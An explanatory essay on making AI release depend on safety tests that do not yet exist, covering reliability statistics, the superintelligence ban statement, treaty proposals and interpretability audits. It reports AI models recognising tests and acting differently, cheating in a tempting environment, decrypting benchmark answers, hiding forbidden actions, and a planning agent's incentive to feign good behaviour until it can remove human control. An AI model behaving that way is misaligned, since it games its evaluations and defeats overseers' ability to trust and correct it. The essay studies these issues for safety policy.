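# Making permission to deploy AI depend on safety tests that do not yet exist

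## Making release wait for a safety test that has not been invented

Under some proposals, a government would permit the release of an AI system only after seeing evidence of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce. Suppose a law lets a company release a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, only after showing that the model does not deceive the people who operate it. The company could ask the model millions of questions and check every answer, but that would not satisfy the law, because researchers have no accepted test that distinguishes an honest model from one that is honest only when somebody would notice a lie. Regulators of medicines, car exhausts and cryptographic products faced versions of this problem long before AI developers did.

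Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated safety property. An assurance method is a procedure that produces such evidence, such as a test, audit, statistical trial or proof. The assurance milestone is reached when a specified method exists and the responsible body accepts it as good enough to decide on release. A release condition is a rule that makes permission to deploy depend on reaching that milestone, or on the system passing the specified method. In the deception example, the method does not exist, so no one knows when, or whether, the milestone will be reached.

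### The six parts of a release condition

A release condition has six parts, and its drafters can settle each of them or leave it open.

| Part | What it settles | In the deception example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission withheld | What the developer may not yet do | Release to the public; training and in-house use stay legal |
| Property | What the developer must show | The model does not deceive its operators |
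| Method | How the developer shows it | None exists |
| Acceptance criterion | Which result counts as a pass | Perhaps fewer than one deceptive answer in a million |
| Judge | Who decides that the milestone has arrived | A regulator, a panel of scientists or the company itself |
| Default | What the rule allows while the method is missing or late | No release, release, or release with limits |

Parts of a safety test other than the method can also be missing. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, measures each new model against its own risk thresholds. In one biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the next threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and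 Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic had a method and a result but no clear acceptance criterion.

Four designs recur, and they differ mainly in what happens while the test method does not exist. A rule can forbid the product until the method exists. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for this kind of ban on AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. A rule can also set a fixed deadline that binds whether or not the method is ready, as the US Congress did when it set exhaust limits for carmakers in 1970. It can allow release now and demand proof later, as the US does with some cancer drugs that reach patients before the confirming trial is complete. Or it can suspend the developer's duty until the method exists, as the European Commission proposed in 2025 for part of the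 EU's AI Act. The choice affects who has a reason to pay for the research, because a ban leaves the developer to bear the cost of the missing method, while a suspended duty leaves the public to bear the risk.

### Why a method can be missing for a system that anyone can test

An AI model is in some ways unusually easy to test, because a developer can copy it, run it again from the same starting point and change one word of the input at a time. But this does not guarantee that a test will show whether the model meets the rule's requirement.

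Sometimes a test is too easy to find a model's limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR (2026) wanted an upper bound on the model's abilities, but would have had to build harder tasks to get one. It instead used trends from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement may well be right, but it is not a measured limit.

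Other properties do not show in the output at all. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents internally as true, which a tester cannot see by reading only the answer. Even when every failure is visible, a test can never show that none remain, though a tester can calculate how much evidence a clean record provides.

### What a run of tests without failure can show

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with the same probability p, that the trials are independent of one another, and that they are representative of real use. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p under which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest value that survives is the solution of

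(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails less than once in a hundred trials, and supporting a claim of less than once in a million takes about three million. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 4.7 million trials for the same claim. One in a million is a reasonable standard for a popular product, since a model that handles a hundred million requests a day would still fail about a hundred times a day at that rate.

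Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago, with far stricter reliability requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied the same formula to a common aviation requirement, a probability of failure of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running one unit should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or about 114 years with ten thousand units running at once.

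The two NASA researchers then considered ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a curve to an experiment in which removing a handful of bugs had cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. On that curve, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Another way is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would require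 the same impossible amount of testing. Having one AI model check another relies on a similar assumption, that the two will rarely fail together.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has worked for t hours without failure has an even chance of working for another t hours. If the rule requires even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure. An observer who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must, in effect, believe in the million before testing starts. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, since the common faults show up first. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much running time improved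 the average time between failures less than fourfold.

They also considered evidence from other sources, such as a good record of the development process or a proof about the design, and found that combining it with testing helps, but not enough. They did not think the requirements were foolish, since even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Testing could not demonstrate the level of safety needed, and this limit is acknowledged in later standards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

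AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can copy a model at little cost. Three million eight-hour tasks would take one copy about 2,700 years, but ten thousand copies could finish them in a hundred days. Someone must still decide whether each run failed, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The assumptions behind the 3/n rule are a larger problem.

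### Which assumptions AI models break

The rule needs trials that resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, and they had in mind programs with a fixed job, which a general-purpose model does not have. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists ways a model can change after testing. Customers train it further, and researchers have removed safeguards with a few hostile training examples, for as little as 200 dollars. Developers attach tools that add new abilities. If a model keeps learning after release, its behavior drifts from its test results.

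It is harder to notice when tests are not independent. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, describes a test suite for extreme behaviour such as blackmail and attempted murder. The suite consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios. If a model treats the variants of each scenario alike, a thousand variants are closer to three independent trials than to a thousand, and the 3/n rule then gives almost no useful bound on the failure rate. Anthropic withheld the full results for a different reason. The model often stated that it was in a test, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in real use.

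Researchers call this evaluation awareness, where an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. The answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. Because the researchers explicitly asked the models to tell tests from real use, they treat these figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted.

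Models sometimes notice, unprompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found awareness of being tested, tied to a concrete choice, in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

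A regulator would need that number, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that when models say they are in a test, recognising this has little effect on what they do. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, on long tasks where the model meets a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the fear is that models will behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test changed little, but telling it what the test was for raised its success rate a great deal if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it a great deal if the purpose was wrong.

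A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. It may also conflict less with the OpenAI result than it appears to, since the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. Either way, three million trials without a failure would put a bound on the model's failure rate in tests, but a release condition concerns its failure rate in use. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside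 evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Burden of proof, or a ban under another name

The main argument for this kind of release condition is that the developer should bear the consequences when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If a regulator must prove a model dangerous before stopping it, the developer can release the model simply because no test exists to prove the danger. A release condition reverses this by holding the model back until a test exists and the model passes it. The closest equivalent in ordinary engineering is the safety case, a document in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a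 practice in which the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it is not. The developer built the system, knows most about it and stands to profit, so it seems fair that the developer should produce the evidence.

One objection to this is that a condition nobody can meet is effectively a ban. Butler and Finelli described their own field as caught in "a terrible bind" because engineers could either lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up on showing by experiment that it has been met. A legislature that does neither has in effect forbidden the product. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a criterion of less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this directly would take thirty million years of operation without such an event.

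In their sketch, they argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm even if it tried, which avoids the direct route. This argument works only while testers can set an upper limit on what a model can do, and METR could not do that for Mythos 5 by testing alone. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A supporter of release conditions can accept all of this and fairly reply that it is a reason to wait. But that reply defends a ban, so supporters who give it should make the case for a ban to the public.

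Some demanding conditions can be met. If the criterion were fewer than one failure in a thousand, on tasks that the judge accepts as representative, about three thousand trials without a failure would meet it. But a rule that requires only that a system be "shown to be safe", with no number and no named judge, can remain a ban for as long as anyone with a say is unconvinced.

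## The call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, reported over 50,000 signatories in its newsletter. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

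The signatories agree on little else. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pope's adviser on AI. Chinese researchers also signed, including Zeng Yi, who said at an event transcribed by Pekingnology that there was as yet no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough and no practical way to do it.

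The institute also published a US poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because someone who wants regulation, or has no opinion, may still want their own country to develop it first.

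In March 2023, the same institute had organised an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It was clear which systems the letter covered and when the pause could end at the earliest. The 2025 statement sets no end date for its prohibition, which would last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public accepts it. That could take three years or never happen.

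### What the sentence leaves open

The statement settles two of the six parts of a release condition fairly clearly. The permission withheld is permission to develop, which is much broader than permission to release, because a company could not build a superintelligence even for its own use. The default is that nobody builds one.

The statement's condition for lifting the ban is vague. Scientists must agree that development "will be done" safely, which is a prediction about the developers as well as a finding about the technology. A sound method used by a careless company would not meet the condition. The statement gives no method for showing safety and no acceptance criterion, and it doesn't say who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus.

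Signatories have filled these gaps in incompatible ways. In Hardin's release, Bengio asks for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, asks for "adequate safety measures" and denies that the statement is a ban in the usual sense. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be beyond anyone's understanding or control. If he is right, no evidence could ever justify lifting the prohibition. Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed although he does not believe anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk to be far lower than it is now, but does not require it to be zero.

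Scientific consensus would be hard to measure even with an agreed criterion for safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If a later survey put that share at 15%, someone would have to decide whether this was a broad consensus, whether 10% was the right level of risk to ask about, and whether to count researchers employed by AI companies.

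### A permanent ban, an arbitrary one, or a direction

Critics attacked the conditions for lifting the ban more than the ban itself. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. He also argued that any real version of the policy would need a global body with enormous power, and that such a version "would not feel nice to sign". A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

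A ban could also become permanent if the industry could not restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment momentum drives recent progress and that markets are easily scared, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of staying stopped for an extremely long time is low. She compares people with this worry to a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Her view seems stronger, since lost momentum would slow a restart but would not remove the reasons for wanting one.

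Defenders of the statement replied that it was never meant to be a policy. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people first need to learn how many others share a goal, and can then work out specific plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised by Ball's objection because he supposed the drafters had added the "until" clause as a concession to people like Ball. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to implement.

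Tegmark's analogy addresses how a ban's terms get defined, but not what evidence would lift it. Legislatures could fill in the definitions because the campaigners wanted child labour to end for good, so nobody had to specify what evidence would bring it back. The ban in the 2025 statement, however, is meant to be one that can end. Developers who might fund safety research under such a ban would want to know what result would end it, which a statement of direction does not specify.

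### A treaty that two governments could lift

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty that shows what maintaining the ban might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit is well below the computation used to train today's leading models. To prevent secret training, the treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep it in monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a hidden cluster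 of that size would need two years to reach the prohibited level, or four at a more realistic half speed.

A fixed limit would weaken over time because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations in five years' time would match one that takes 243 (3^5) times as many today, or about 2.4 × 10^26. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. This is its most intrusive provision, and the drafters say they dislike it. Countries that broke the rules, or that never joined, would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their computing facilities.

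This is close to what Ball feared. The drafters concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but reply that an uncontrolled race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

The paper suggests several conditions for lifting the treaty's restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But it leaves the details open, and the treaty's articles on revision and duration don't make any of these conditions a legal test. The treaty has no end date. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend it by consensus, and each member could veto changes proposed by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries could recommend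 amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Any country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Under this treaty, then, two governments decide whether to lift the ban. Either can keep it in force even if every scientist agrees that superintelligence is safe, but together they can lift it without any such agreement. The drafters foresee that this might happen if leaders suspected that a secret project was close to success. Leaders might weigh that danger against the danger of cancelling the treaty and building superintelligence themselves, and end the ban before the assurance milestone was met.

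### Agents that behavioural tests cannot clear

About eighteen months before the statement, Bengio and Russell had helped to make a narrower proposal with a more exact reason for it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, discusses long-term planning agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over a long period and plan for it far better than people can.

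Suppose a developer trains such an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold when they dislike what it does. The agent would collect more if people could not withhold the reward, so a sufficiently good planner has an incentive to remove their control when it has the opportunity, and to behave well until then. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, asks how a tester could discover this tendency without giving the agent that opportunity. Good behaviour reveals little if the agent can tell that the test offers no real chance of escape. But if escape is possible, an agent that fails the test could cause the accident the tester wanted to prevent.

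Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. Governments have to withhold permission before the agent is built, because the danger would already exist by the time a developer could test the finished agent.

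The argument is strong against tests of behaviour if the agent can tell a test from real use. Today's models often can, but the evidence is mixed on how much this changes their behaviour. The argument is weaker against methods that examine an agent's internal workings or prove something about its design, because neither requires giving the agent a chance to escape. Regulators also need a definition of "sufficiently capable" that they can apply before the agent exists. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) supports the ban but notes that an agent which keeps learning after release blurs the line between training and use. A developer could therefore obey a rule against building dangerous agents, yet release one that becomes dangerous later.

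### Months of lead and years of research

By late 2026 the dispute had moved from campaigners to the people building and forecasting frontier AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with the models. Two months later his company delayed training its next model, and he proposed principles for legislation. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise.

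The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, responded the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and that the US should use the time to negotiate with China. The group thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would want the US to resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

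Much of this disagreement is about how long the missing research will take and how long the US could pause before China caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the US alone. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also from the AI Futures Project, puts the lead at several months. If the research takes a year, a careful leader might almost finish it before losing the lead. If it takes ten, only an agreement with China can provide enough time. The group also doubts that a strict domestic limit would be enough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of computing power that US companies spend on making models more capable at 15% would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, which they consider "most likely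 insufficient". Nobody knows how long the research will take, and Amodei gives no estimate that would support his confidence.

Westover also rejects a compromise in which a company may deploy a model once outside auditors accept its safety case, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgements with no principled basis under heavy commercial pressure. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, though they might also hold some models back for too long. Westover would rather limit research directly now and seek an international ban until there is a science of building such models safely. Lifting that ban would also depend on a condition, since somebody would have to judge whether the new science is good enough.

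### The genome editors' version of the same condition

Biologists had already used almost the same wording about human gene editing. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington. They discussed heritable editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm and so of later generations. The organisers stated that it would be irresponsible to use it until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The statement did not specify a test, and nobody was responsible for announcing that consensus had been reached.

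The requirement for societal consensus weakened first. In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies advised that regulators could permit clinical trials under strict criteria. It asked for continuing public participation, which is much easier to arrange than consensus.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong the week of his announcement, condemned the experiment as irresponsible. They also said it was time to define a rigorous path towards proper trials, so the breach led them to specify the milestone rather than abandon it.

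An international commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society did most of that work in *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020).

| Part | 2015 summit | 2020 commission |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | Precise edits, made reliably, with no undesired changes |
| Method | None | Laboratory comparison of edited and unedited embryos |
| Acceptance criterion | None | Among others, no significant excess of new mutations over unedited embryos |
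| Judge | Society at large | National regulators, advised by an international scientific panel |
| Default | No clinical use | No pregnancy |

The commission found that no one had met the criteria. There was also no reliable way to check an embryo for a mixture of edited and unedited cells, which editing can produce. A biopsy samples only a few cells, and sequencing every cell would destroy the embryo. The commission made no comparable attempt to define societal consensus, and instead asked each country to hold an extensive public debate before deciding for itself.

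This history partly answers the charge that such a condition must be arbitrary, since within five years experts had turned "resolved" into criteria that a laboratory could try to meet. It does less to answer the charge that the condition would be permanent. A third summit, in London in 2023, still found heritable editing unacceptable. In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy, together with the industry's trade association, asked for a ten-year international moratorium, returning to a fixed term such as the 2023 AI letter had proposed. Later that year Preventive, a US start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe, so private investors are now paying for some of the missing evidence.

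A ban on superintelligence would be harder to sustain than the ban on heritable editing, for two reasons. The first is that waiting would cost AI companies a great deal, whereas it costs the medical industry little, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The second is that a breach could be far more harmful. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the prohibition survived it, but Scher and colleagues designed their treaty on the assumption that a single breach, by anyone anywhere, could leave no chance to recover.

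## Interpretability or mathematical proof as the condition of release

Westover proposes a ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful models safely. Such a ban needs some account of what that science would produce. Researchers most often name two candidates, interpretability and formal verification. Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification. Both could in principle catch a model that behaves well only when somebody is watching. A regulator could not rely on interpretability until somebody had measured how often it misses a dangerous model, or on a proof until somebody had shown that it proves the right property.

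### How researchers read a model

A language model converts the words it receives into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. Its developers can inspect every number in this calculation, but the numbers have no labels because they come from training rather than from a programmer.

Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes how researchers have tried to work out what the parts of a model represent. They began with single neurons, the small units of the calculation, and found some in image models that responded to recognisable things like cars or wheels. In language models, most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was superposition: a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts,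 researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal state as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, had meanings that people could name. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

Researchers can check a feature's label by changing the feature and observing how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features activate one another. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

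Amodei hoped that these tools would become a kind of brain scan that would find a tendency to deceive or seek power before a company released the model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but Amodei expected a dependable scan of very advanced models to take five to ten years. He opposed legally requiring such scans at that stage because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability in testing, and governments to restrict chip exports to China to give the research more time.

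### What the tools can find in late 2026

The target year is now a month away, and two leading teams have narrowed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

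This is partly because the need has become more urgent. Developers currently catch many problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, tests that rely only on a model's output will catch fewer problems.

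Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, thinks the original aim is more achievable than most of the field believes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. They had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of an old image model, but ordinary improvements to the design made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

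Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because a researcher may know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the network does with them together. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in 2017 with a simple microprocessor. They had complete access to its parts while it ran old video games, but the standard methods of neuroscience did not reveal how it worked.

A regulator would care more about how often researchers' tools find a dangerous flaw than about how much of a model they understand. To study this, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it. In an early exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The team that failed could only question the model from outside.

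Later experiments give a more mixed picture. *Pando* (2026) compares tools that look inside a model with auditors who only question it, and varies whether the model explains its own behaviour truthfully. When the explanations were truthful, questioning did as well as or better than every tool that looked inside. Interpretability is therefore most useful when a model explains itself badly or dishonestly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly finds that auditors who could only question the models did much better on those that mentioned the planted bias in their written reasoning. The correlation between mentioning the bias and the auditors' success was 0.79. Regulators most need to catch models that hide their biases, and these models are harder to catch by questioning alone.

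Interpretability tools are still changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The new version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Results at that stage are far from being a test that a law could specify.

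### The number a regulator would need

None of these results measures what share of dangerous models an inspection would miss, or what share of harmless ones it would flag. Both rates matter. Suppose a regulator inspects 2,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive, with a tool that catches 95% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The tool catches 95 deceptive models and misses five, which go on sale. It also flags 95 honest models, so half of the models that fail the inspection are honest.

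Measuring how often a tool misses deceptive models requires its own test. By the 3/n rule, to show that the tool misses fewer than one in a hundred, researchers would have to run it on about 300 deceptive models without a miss, and those models would have to resemble the ones the regulator will meet. Researchers can plant flaws in 300 models, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted flaws can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether those results carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

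Lindsey mentions natural cases in which models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. A collection of such cases would make a better test than planted flaws, but it would contain only deceptions that had already been caught.

### Whether an explanation should decide

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that even good explanations of a model's internals should not be the deciding condition for its use. They write mainly about AI in areas such as health care, credit, hiring and criminal justice, and accept that looking inside a model gives useful evidence.

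Konrad and colleagues start from the fact that models do some tasks well and others badly. In one field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a complex managerial problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should permit particular uses instead of whole models. They also point out that societies already license experts whose minds nobody can inspect. A medical board can license a surgeon without understanding how her brain works, because it can examine her, monitor her results and take away her licence.

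Finally, they argue that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. They cite a clinical experiment that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

They propose six requirements in place of explanation. The permission must cover a defined use, someone independent must be able to check the outputs, and the operator must monitor performance after release. There must also be a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each requirement scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so missing any one blocks permission. This would still be a strict condition for release. One review found that only 62 of 692 documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration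 contained a forward-looking study of performance after release. But regulators already know how to run the procedures that most of these requirements call for.

The best reply is about deception, and Amodei had already made it in his essay. He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable. A deceptive model's good record may be part of the deception, unlike a surgeon's, which is evidence of skill because she cannot easily fake her patients' recovery. Monitoring and withdrawal also work only after something has gone wrong. That may be soon enough for a system that assesses loans, but it could be too late for one that can cause irreversible harm.

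Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to find deceptive goals, but argue that the 53-point gap shows that understanding does not imply control. This is a weak objection, because a regulator deciding on release only needs to detect a problem. If an inspection finds signs of deceit, the regulator can refuse permission and leave the repair to the developer. The experiment arguably supports inspection, since the model's internal states contained a warning that its output often lacked.

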